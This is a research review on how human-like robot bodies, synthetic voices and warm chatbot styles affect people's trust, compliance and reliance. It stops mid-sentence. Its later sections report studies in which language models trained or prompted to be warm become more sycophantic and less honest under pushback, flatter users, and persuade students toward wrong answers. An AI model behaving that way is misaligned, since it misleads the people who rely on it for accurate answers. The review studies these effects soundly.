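Researchers can't set real fires to study evacuations, so they compare virtual evacuations with staged ones. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered test, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. They had run an evacuation study in a real building, and they recreated it in virtual reality. In both versions, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of the near, familiar ones. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot closely matched between the two versions.

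That gives the 59% figure some support, but the matched test involved an alarm and a robot that chose an odd exit. It did not include gunfire, flames or a guide with a record of wrong turns. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* (2024) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that virtual and physical results agreed in some scenarios but not in others, although some of the older studies used an ordinary screen instead of a headset.

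The realism of the emergency seems to matter. The Georgia Tech group also ran evacuations on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot as a guide. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. With smoke in the corridor, people overlooked similar mistakes. A company that tested its guide robot only on a screen could wrongly conclude that users will stop trusting it after a failure.

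### What human-like features add across many studies

A car has no human body, which makes it a useful comparison. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third rode in the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, a female gender and a human voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, though the two drove identically. When another driver caused an unavoidable collision, people with Iris stayed calmer and blamed their car less.

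Since the driving was the same, the extra trust did not come from performance. But it was not necessarily overtrust. The experiment did not vary how well the car drove, so we can't tell whether the lower trust in the nameless car was closer to what its driving warranted. Staying calm in a passenger seat is also different from relying on a car, for example by looking away from the road.

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled much more evidence in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction*. They screened 4,856 abstracts and kept 78 studies, with around 6,000 participants, that compared more and less human-like robots. For trust, they found a d of 0.73, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This means the average person with the more human-like robot trusts it more than about 77%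 of people with the less human-like one trust theirs. But the interval around this estimate is wide, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

Human-like features changed people's opinions of the robot more than their behaviour. They did not consistently improve how well people performed a task with the robot, and behaviour improved only where the feature served the task. For example, a robot that looks at an object before reaching for it could plausibly help, because its partner can see where it is about to reach and move a hand out of the way. Human-like appearance alone changed little besides how people perceived the robot. This fits the idea in Brooks's work that a robot's appearance acts as a promise, and it suggests that the promise mainly affects people's questionnaire answers.

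The behaviour of Holbrook's participants can be converted roughly to the same scale. The usual method is to divide the odds of following the human-like agent by the odds of following the plain one, then multiply the natural logarithm of the result by 0.55.

| Evidence | Plainer agent | More human-like agent | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone task, on screen (Holbrook and colleagues) | 65.1% of disagreements reversed | 67.9% reversed | 0.07 |
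| Virtual emergency, as Hong reports it | 49% followed | 69% followed | 0.46 |
| Trust in robots, pooled (Roesler and colleagues) | – | – | 0.73 |

Both behavioural effects are smaller than the pooled effect on trust, and one is close to zero. The virtual emergency study conflicts with the pooled finding that appearance alone does not change behaviour. It is a single study, and its two robots may have differed in more than appearance. But most of the studies that Roesler and colleagues pooled involved no danger, and a human-like companion may influence people most when they are in danger.

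Roesler's figure also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. To test that, a study has to vary both reliability and human-likeness, and measure whether trust in the human-like robot falls as far as it should when the robot becomes less reliable.

### How much is the body, and how much the situation?

In the virtual emergency, no one went towards the danger when the robot was off, 49% did with the non-humanoid and 69% did with the humanoid. On those numbers, the human-like body accounts for roughly 20 of the 69 points, or 29%, and the other 49 come with any robot that says it knows the way. In the drone task, the humanoid's share is about 3 points out of 68. At Georgia Tech, more than 90% followed a robot with little resemblance to a human body. So even in the study where the body mattered most, something else accounts for over two thirds of the following.

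Stress may help explain why people follow unreliable robots, but it can't be necessary. Wagner argues that people who use service or teaching robots are usually relaxed and think about how well the robot is doing, while people in an emergency tend to be tense, confused and pliable, and react without weighing its performance. The difference between the on-screen simulations and the smoky corridor supports him. However, Holbrook's online participants had no smoke or screams around them and still deferred to a robot that was guessing. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) also cites experiments without any emergency in which people threw books in the bin because a robot in the room told them to, or carried out its odd requests after seeing it make errors. Even the 2016 volunteers may not have been frightened. According to The Christian Science Monitor,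 one of the researchers' explanations was that participants knew they were in no real danger.

People in all these situations are uncertain, including those in a strange building with an alarm ringing, and uncertainty may explain more than fear does. In Holbrook's online experiment, people who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at 50 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who kept theirs.

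The effect of authority is harder to separate out. The Georgia Tech team suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Its label, its lights and the researchers' request to follow it all gave it an official role. Some volunteers may have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook similarly describes people who no longer feel responsible because the robot is "in charge". In one of his lab's studies, over half of the participants delayed their evacuation because the robot told them to stay, as they might for a person in charge.

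However, in the drone experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers to match its answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this to mean that people did so at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and were not simply obeying it. The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because participants gave them after the task, when someone who had just reversed five decisions because the robot disagreed had a reason to rate it as intelligent.

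People may also follow a robot because they see no alternative. Wagner and colleagues count following as a sign of trust only if the person knows there is an alternative.

Their formula for risk, the loss multiplied by its probability, shows why a bad record may not be enough to put people off. Suppose someone in the smoky corridor thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot will lead them to a dead end and a 30% chance that the fire has cut off the front door. If both would be equally bad, following the robot is less risky than heading for the front door, even though one failure in five is a dreadful record for an emergency guide. An outside observer tends to judge the robot by its record alone, which leaves out the alternative the person is comparing it with.

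That excuse applies to the Georgia Tech study, where smoke lay between the volunteers and the familiar door. It does not apply to the 2023 version of the virtual emergency, where participants knew the exits were usable and saw other people escape through them, or to the drone task, where the alternative was to press the same button again.

Whether people can take control of a robot also matters. Earlier experiments with human operators, who could interrupt a robot and take over, found that poor performance lowered their trust, and a meta-analysis of 11 studies found that performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust in robots. Wagner and colleagues, who cite both, point out that an evacuee has no controls and can only follow or walk away. An operator also sees the robot make mistakes at its intended task as they happen. Similarly, the only thing that reduced people's reliance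 on the robot at Georgia Tech was an obvious error during the emergency.

A human-like body could still have an effect of its own. One explanation from the virtual emergency study is that stress narrows attention and strengthens the urge to stay close to others, which can mislead people who take a fallible machine for a well-meaning companion. If so, a human-like body influences people by making the robot seem well-meaning. Mao and Reani's studies of chat assistants also found that seeming human was most closely linked to perceived goodwill. This would explain why the humanoid gained 20 points in a fire but hardly anything in an image-sorting task, where company doesn't help.

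An experiment testing this would have to give both bodies the same voice and the same words in the same fire. Of these experiments, only the drone task clearly did so, and the machine without a face was as persuasive as the one with a face.

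## Does a human-like voice make people accept wrong answers?

In the drone task, a machine with no face did as well as a humanoid as long as it could talk, so speech may matter more than a body. But "a human-like voice" can mean at least three things: speech rather than text, a voice that sounds like a person rather than a machine, or a particular accent, pitch or pace. Evidence about one doesn't carry over to the others. Most of the experiments also keep the quality of the answers constant, so they can show that people think better of a voice, but not that they believe its mistakes.

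### Adding speech to text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults asked what looked like a chatbot 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers. About half only read them, and the rest also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere.

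People who heard the voice gave slightly higher accuracy ratings. In the study's statistical model, a typical participant has about a 33% chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" without the voice and 38% with it. The voice made no difference to perceived risk, to people's intention to check, or to how trustworthy they found the system at the end. Its effect on accuracy ratings was weakest for medication, where people were most doubtful to begin with.

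The published figures make this small effect look more certain than it is. The paper reports a voice coefficient of 0.10 with a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate could vary by chance) of 0.004. That is implausibly small for a comparison between two groups whose members varied widely in how generously they rated. The same paper reports a standard error of 0.03 for the voice's effect on perceived risk. If the true standard error for accuracy was about that size, the data would still support a voice effect, but with less than the near certainty the table implies.

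Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, support that reading. They re-analysed 1,485 of the same participants, split about equally among four generations, and got a voice coefficient of 0.11 with a much wider margin of error. Because they reused the data, this is not an independent replication. The voice raised accuracy ratings by a similar amount in every generation. Age mattered more, because the gap between Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) and Millennials was more than twice the gap between speech and text. Generation Z rated the answers as least accurate and the system as least human-like. But Baby Boomers found the system more human-like than average and rated its answers as less accurate than average, so higher ratings for human-likeness did not always come with higher ratings for accuracy across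 age groups.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is an abstract of the same work, with 1,530 participants listed. It adds that Baby Boomers were more likely to say they would check answers about medication and health, while Generation Z was more likely to check answers about cooking.

In the 2024 experiment, half of the participants also saw answers that began "Here's what I found", and the other half saw "Here's what the system found". The word "I" had no overall effect on any rating and didn't make the system seem more human. When the system used "I", people did rate medication answers as slightly more accurate and less risky, and career answers as slightly less accurate and riskier. A speculative explanation in the paper is that "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs but like someone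 with mere opinions on careers. This may be right, but both effects are about half the size of the already small voice effect, and they come from tables that test more than 50 effects, a few of which would look reliable by chance. Participants may also have stopped noticing the opening after reading it 20 times.

Participants in this experiment did not have to make any decisions, and the answers did not vary in quality. If the answers were good, the people who rated them higher were more accurate. The text also stayed on the screen while the voice read it. Someone who asks a smart speaker about a drug dose has no text to go back to, and might find an error harder to spot.

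Two other experiments come closer to the question. In Holbrook's drone task, people gave way about four points more often to the machine when it spoke than when it used a text box. Its advice was random, so the extra reversals were not an improvement. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Krantz and colleagues in which a robot's mistakes lowered people's trust ratings when it couldn't speak, but when it could, people found it about as trustworthy as a robot that behaved perfectly. If that result holds up, the ability to talk may keep a machine's errors from lowering people's trust in it, although trust ratings don't show whether people would follow its advice.

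### Natural voices against mechanical ones

Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, argues that lifelike voices lead people to overestimate what a system can do. Her team based this on a review of earlier research and real-world cases, according to LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025). Experiments that directly compare two voices support the idea less than one might expect.

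Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose imaginary patients in a German-language online experiment. In each of eight cases, participants read the symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation that agreed or disagreed with them, with no written version, as with a smart speaker, and chose again. Four of the recommendations came in an expressive synthetic voice with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm" (German for "um"), and four in a flat, slightly slower, lower-pitched voice.

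Over 648 trials, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The researchers treat this difference as evidence of confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what one already believes. But people have little reason to change an answer the AI has just endorsed, so a difference would appear even without bias. The confidence ratings are better evidence of bias, because they rose by about one point out of seven after agreement but hardly fell after disagreement.

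The voice made no detectable difference to any of this, even though participants rated the expressive voice as more human-like, warmer and more trustworthy. They rated the two voices as equally competent.

There was no detectable difference in how often people gave way to the two voices, but each voice contradicted people only about 160 times, so the true gap could be as much as 11 percentage points in either direction. The estimated odds of giving way were slightly higher with the human-like voice, at about 1.16 times those with the flat one. The confidence result is firmer, because the data rule out a voice effect larger than about a third of the effect of agreement.

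The expressive voice may also have sounded less sure than the flat one, which never hesitated. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research showing that pauses such as "um" affect how confident a speaker sounds, and sounding less sure could have offset the effect of seeming more human. People also found both voices fairly artificial, so a recording of a real person might have produced a different result.

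The researchers used a convenience sample of people from their extended networks and 16 people who took part at an event in return for a slice of pizza. Of the whole sample, 85% were under 35. A more serious problem for this question is that the researchers never scored any diagnosis as correct. They are not doctors, and they wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset. A participant who gave way to the AI could have been making a mistake or correcting one, so the experiment can't show whether people accept errors. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat voice style as a main way to reduce biased decisions. That is a reasonable guess, but an experiment of this size can't establish it.

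Haresamudram and colleagues used a far larger sample but measured only opinions. Each of their 800 participants watched a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto helping someone plan a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices: a real man's, the same recording distorted to sound robotic, a modern AI-generated voice, or the older text-to-speech voice built into a Mac. The voice had a clear effect on how human-like Otto seemed. The body also had an effect, but the speaker unexpectedly seemed slightly more human-like than the robot.

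Neither the voice nor the body reliably changed trust. The researchers measured both person-like trust (competence, benevolence and integrity) and tool-like trust (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). The main analysis leaves out the distorted voice because 32 viewers complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. In that analysis, the result for tool-like trust just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), so a small effect remains possible. But with nearly 200 viewers per voice, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, less than half of the 0.73 that Roesler and colleagues found for human-like robots in general.

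But Otto booked the holiday without a mistake, so viewers had good reason to trust it whatever it sounded like, and trust was high throughout. The voice might matter more when listeners don't know how well the system performs or have just seen it fail.

*Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance* (Becker, Braach and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility with Battleship, a game in which players guess where ships lie hidden on a grid. First, 60 people helped choose a natural and a mechanical voice. Another 68 then played the game with a robot assistant, and the researchers recorded whether they took its advice and how quickly they responded. Players were more likely to rely on the robot with the natural voice, even after it had repeatedly given wrong advice. They also saw it as safer, but the natural voice had no direct effect on trust.

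Becker and colleagues conclude that natural voices can increase compliance but might not lead to over-reliance, which seems milder than this result calls for. Both parts of their conclusion could be true. If a natural voice makes players take more good advice as well as more bad advice, the harm depends on how often the robot is right, as in the worked example of the plain and human-like voices. The natural voice was also easier to understand, which may itself lead players to take more advice. Still, people most need to hold back when an assistant has just been wrong several times, and in this game the natural voice made them hold back less.

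Voice quality can also influence choices that have no right answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that when Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) changed the quality of a synthetic voice but kept the options the same, people's choices shifted. Dubiel and colleagues call this a potential dark pattern, a design that nudges users towards something they might not otherwise choose. A shop could use a better voice for the product it wants to sell, and this could influence customers without making them believe anything false.

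### Accent, pace and liking the voice

Speaking style can also affect trust, and some of its effects depend on how the system behaves. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues in which people invested money with a system that spoke in one of several synthetic British accents. They invested more with a standard southern accent than with regional ones such as Liverpool's or Birmingham's, but only when the system gave them good returns. The effect of a smile seems to depend less on the system's behavior. Haresamudram and colleagues cite later work by Torre and others in which a "smiling" voice raised trust and kept it up despite evidence that the speaker did not deserve it.

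These experiments suggest that a pleasant style could be harmless in one system and misleading in another, probably depending on how clearly users can see the results, as they can when their money doesn't come back.

*Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026) reports an online experiment with 580 people that combined lively or flat intonation with fast or slow speech. Lively intonation made the assistant more attractive as a companion when it spoke quickly. People who found it more attractive in this way also trusted it more, partly because it seemed more human to them.

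A University of Kansas study by Andrew Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for security in a survey of 277 people who use voice assistants. According to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk once enjoyment was taken into account. Chen suggests that people use their feelings as a guide because they can't see what goes on behind the technology.

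That interpretation fits the experiments in which human-like cues raise perceived goodwill more than perceived ability. But a survey of existing users can't establish which came first, since worrying about security may make people enjoy their assistant less or notice its human qualities less. Perceived security risk also differs from perceived accuracy. Someone may be relaxed about having a smart speaker's microphone in the kitchen and still doubt its answers about tax.

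### Ratings and behaviour come apart

| Evidence | What varied | Ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Believing Anthropomorphism* | Speech added to text | Accuracy slightly up, overall trustworthiness unchanged | Not measured |
| Holbrook and colleagues, drone task | Speech against a text box | No reliable difference in perceived intelligence | About four points more reversals with speech |
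| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Expressive against flat voice | Trustworthiness up, competence unchanged | No detectable difference |
| Haresamudram and colleagues | Four voices, two bodies | Human-likeness up, trust unchanged | Not measured |
| Becker and colleagues | Natural against mechanical voice | Perceived safety up, no direct effect on trust | More reliance despite wrong advice |
| *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* | Intonation and pace | Attraction up with lively, fast speech | Not measured |
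| KU News, on the Kansas survey | Nothing (a survey) | More enjoyment goes with less perceived risk | Not measured |

In both the self-diagnosis experiment and the Battleship game, people's trust ratings did not match their actions. The self-diagnosis participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy but followed it no more often, while the Battleship players relied more on the natural voice without reporting more trust. Torre, in *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, a thesis built on five experiments, criticises voice research for often using stated opinions that do not predict trusting behaviour. Her alternative is the investment game, in which people show their trust by handing over money. A survey of the field cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues similarly found that human-like voices are generally more likeable and often more credible, but that evidence of their persuasiveness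 is inconsistent.

A human-like voice reliably makes a system seem more human and more pleasant, and sometimes makes it seem slightly more accurate. The evidence that it makes people act on wrong answers is limited to results from the 68 Battleship players and a gap of about four points in the drone task. Both suggest that it does, but neither is strong enough to show how large the effect is.

### How to test for it

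A better experiment would have the assistant answer questions with known answers and get some of them wrong. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) already contains half of this design. Its researchers gave people helpful or false clues to a puzzle, in either a human or a robotic voice. One group heard a real woman's voice confidently say that a rule concerned the sizes of some gems when it did not. The researchers had also checked beforehand, with 400 people, that listeners recognised the robotic voice as non-human. The experiment would also need to count how often people act on the false clues.

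To test this, participants would answer each question alone, get the assistant's answer, and then answer again, as in Schemmer's method. One group would read the assistant's answers, another would hear them in a mechanical voice, and a third would hear them in a natural voice, all with the same wording. The main measure would be relative self-reliance. Researchers would also measure relative AI reliance to see whether the voice makes people accept more right answers too.

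Such an experiment needs more people than most of these studies had. Suppose people keep their correct answer 60% of the time when a mechanical voice contradicts them and 50% of the time when a natural one does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment needs about 385 cases per voice in which the person was right and the assistant wrong. If each participant gets 16 questions, the assistant is wrong on four, and the person's first answer is right 65% of the time, each participant provides about 2.6 such cases. The experiment therefore needs roughly 150 people per voice, and more if the same people tend to switch every time. Testing whether a natural voice reduces resistance to wrong answers more than it increases acceptance of right ones takes about twice as many cases.

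A fair test would need voices that are equally easy to understand and sound equally confident, since tone can signal certainty whether or not the speaker sounds human. A comprehension question after each answer would show whether listeners understood the voices equally well.

However, people don't usually write down their own answer before they ask a smart speaker something, so a further group could ask, listen, and then either accept the answer or press a button to look it up. *Believing Anthropomorphism* asked people whether they would check, and the voice made no difference to what they said. The voice could still affect how often they press the button, which is what matters when an answer about medication is false.

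## Does a warm manner hide, or even cause, unreliability?

In the voice experiments, the answers stayed the same whichever voice spoke them. A chatbot's friendliness is harder to separate from its answers because one language model produces both. Training the model to sound kinder may change how often it is right, so warmth could raise people's trust while making the system less reliable.

### Training a model to be warm

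Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warm makes it less reliable. From about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by users, they picked 1,617, spread evenly over factual questions, advice, creative and technical requests, refusals and everything else. GPT-4o then rewrote the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. Its instructions, included in the study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, were to keep every factual detail and add little length, while expressing empathy, offering reassurance and writing as if to a trusted friend.

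The researchers retrained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. To measure warmth, they used a program that estimates whether a reply is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after two passes.

The tests had 500 questions each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. The researchers took the medical questions from exams and reworded them as questions about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

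The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. A regression that accounts for differences between tests and models puts the average increase at 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes particular combinations of model, test and message, since none of the four averages reaches 10.

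A 7.4-point rise in an assistant's error rate can lower its accuracy by more than 7.4 points in the cases where it disagrees with the user. By the formula used for the drone task, if a person is right 65% of the time and an assistant 85%, the assistant is right in 75% of their disagreements. If the assistant's error rate rises by 7.4 points, that figure falls to 65%. A user who had learned to trust the earlier version would have no obvious sign of the change except kinder replies.

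The researchers' web summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

### When the user is sad or mistaken

People often tell a friendly chatbot how they feel. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding to each question a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. The gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no reliable difference.

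The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions made more mistakes on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 when it contained neither a false belief nor an emotion. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The two shares that measure appropriate reliance would miss this harm, because they leave out cases in which the assistant agrees with the user from the start.

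The sadness result has not been clearly replicated. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, put questions inside sad, angry, happy and desperate messages. On trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge, the emotional wording lowered their warm models' scores by about 2 points on average and the original models' scores by about 1. They used smaller models and different training data, and pooled the four emotions, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice, in which case their tests would overstate the risk.

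### Is warmth to blame, or retraining?

Retraining can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), and shorter replies tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 points to 7.0.

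In the most important check, the researchers retrained their three largest models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 lower, so retraining didn't by itself cause the warm models' higher error rates. However, the cold style may itself have encouraged accuracy, and the researchers had no version trained on the original replies for comparison.

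Shi and colleagues added that version. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many, and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. They also trained warm versions on a smaller dataset they built from the same kinds of tasks as their tests. The table averages their results for trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge, in percentage points of accuracy. The last column shows a separate test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally.

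| Model | Conversations, original replies | Conversations, warm replies | Test-like tasks, warm replies | Honesty under pressure, test-like tasks, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0 | −23 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 | −9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 | −13 |

Training on the original replies harmed the models about as much as training on the warm ones, and the warm models lost almost no knowledge with test-like tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not from warmth.

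This fits the earlier study better than the two papers' titles suggest. Small models seem to get worse after any retraining on this material, and Llama-8b was also the only model in the Oxford study to lose general knowledge. The Oxford researchers ran their cold check only on larger models, which were largely unharmed by it. So retraining itself may explain most of the small models' losses, while warmth may explain most of the larger models' losses. Training large models on the unchanged replies would help settle this.

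Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself may still be partly to blame. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the Oxford study's instructions to be warm, its trivia accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction doesn't retrain the model, so mismatched training data can't explain the drop. The same instruction had mixed effects on Llama, raising its mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halving its score on medical reasoning. The last column of the table also shows that all three warm models became less honest under pressure, even though their knowledge held up. With only 125 questions in that test, the 9-point drop could be chance, but the 23-point drop is unlikely to be.

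A warm manner therefore seems to harm a model's recall less than its tendency to stick to what it recalls when a user pushes back. The second problem is harder for makers to notice because standard knowledge tests don't include pushback.

### What friendliness does to the user

Studies of the user's side of the gap measure several outcomes, and warmth affects some of them much more than others.

People like warm systems more. In *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 experiment on healthcare chatbots, human-like wording raised a combined rating of how likable, sociable and friendly the chatbot was from 4.57 to 5.60. Klein (2025) pooled experiments on such cues in text chatbots in a meta-analysis, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*.

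*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on warmth over time, two randomised trials with 3,534 people in total. In the main one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by precise amounts. They called the warm versions "relationship-seeking" because these also joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user.

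People rated the warm versions of the chatbot 5.4 points more likeable and 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on scales of 0 to 100, but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, well within chance). People liked the moderately warm versions most, and the warmest put some people off.

The effect on trust is less consistent. A friendly style made no reliable difference to trust in Reani and colleagues' investment adviser, but in *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that people reported more trust in a chatbot when they could adjust its manner themselves. The 60 participants had sliders for eight traits, including decency, vibrancy and subservience, and discussed work stress, a difficult team project and a nightmare with the chatbot. They valued the control and saw the chatbot as more human-like. None of these conversations had a right answer,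 so the extra trust can't be compared with accuracy. The sliders change the instructions that the model receives with each message, and the Oxford study found that warm instructions alone can lower accuracy. A user who turns up the friendliness may therefore trust the chatbot more while making it slightly less accurate.

Reliance matters most for safety, and it has the thinnest evidence. In the four-week trial, people who used a warm chatbot scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, but the score came from a questionnaire about things like acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. As earlier sections noted, such answers are weak evidence of what people do.

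Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), at Delft University of Technology, came closer to measuring behaviour. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, they had 57 people read a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health, in either a friendly or a scientific style. The friendly chatbot used emojis and warned about coffee that might "mess up your cholesterol levels", while the scientific one called filtered coffee "less atherogenic". One of the chatbot's three answers contained an error, and every answer linked to two pages with the correct information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, earning a small bonus for each correct answer.

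The researchers expected the *scientific* style to mislead people more, because it would sound more certain and so lead them to open fewer links and agree with more of its errors. They report that the style influenced how often people opened the linked pages, and that its effects on checking and perceived risk depended on how well people could find and use health information. Their summary of the results lists no effect on agreement or accuracy, but the experiment could reliably detect only a very large one. About 28 people saw the error in each style, so the share who believed it would have had to differ by around 37 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two styles also differed in jargon, not just warmth.

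Flattery may affect behaviour more than other forms of friendliness do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. When nobody told the students the right answers, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong one still persuaded them in 48% of conversations. Of the tactics the researchers found in the transcripts, flattery had the strongest association with successful persuasion. This doesn't prove that flattery works, because the researchers did not control when the chatbots flattered people, and a chatbot may flatter someone who is already starting to agree.

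### What warmth is good for

A friendly manner has benefits that accuracy tests don't measure. In the four-week trial, people felt more connected to and understood by the warm chatbot, by 10.3 points out of 100, and more comfortable telling it personal things, by 2.5 points. This could matter a lot in medicine, where someone may not want to mention how much they drink. The tests in the Oxford study gave the warm and original models identical information, but in real use people might tell a warm assistant about a symptom they would never mention to a cold one.

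An example with invented numbers shows how large this benefit would have to be. Suppose an assistant gives the right advice 80% of the time if the user mentions the key symptom and 40% of the time if not. If warmth lowers both figures by 7 percentage points, the warm assistant gives the right advice more often only if it gets at least 18 more users in every 100 to mention the symptom. The trial's small rise in comfort doesn't directly measure how many more users would mention it, but it gives little reason to expect a gain of that size.

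Warmth may also keep people using a tool that helps them. *Human cues in eHealth to promote lifestyle change* makes this argument about self-help health programmes, which have no therapist to build a relationship with. A human-sounding chatbot might supply some of what is missing. In the four-week trial, however, much of the appeal wore off. The warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. People with warm chatbots were also sadder when the conversations ended, and the month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. The participants came from the general public, so the trial is weak evidence about whether warm chatbots comfort people in distress.

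A cold manner has drawbacks too. A user who says that friends have just humiliated them for believing the earth is flat needs to hear that it is round, but they also need some kindness, and may stop listening without it. This example comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test that scores agreement with false claims separately from kindness.

### Must a kind system be less accurate?

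A reply can be both warm and accurate, since it can acknowledge someone's humiliation and correct their geography in the same sentence. Experiments are needed to show whether current models can do both reliably. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user pressed each model over five messages, and another model judged whether the tested model gave in, flattered the user or ignored their feelings.

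With an ordinary prompt, the eight models gave in to or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the relevant conversations, although seven of them rarely came across as cold. The exception, xAI's Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic and by far the coldest. These percentages don't measure how often sycophancy happens in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the conversations to provoke it. When they had two versions of a scenario, they also preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had already failed.

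The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, for example from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra, but every model also became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to people's feelings in 42% of the relevant conversations, up from 5.5%. A third prompt asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth:

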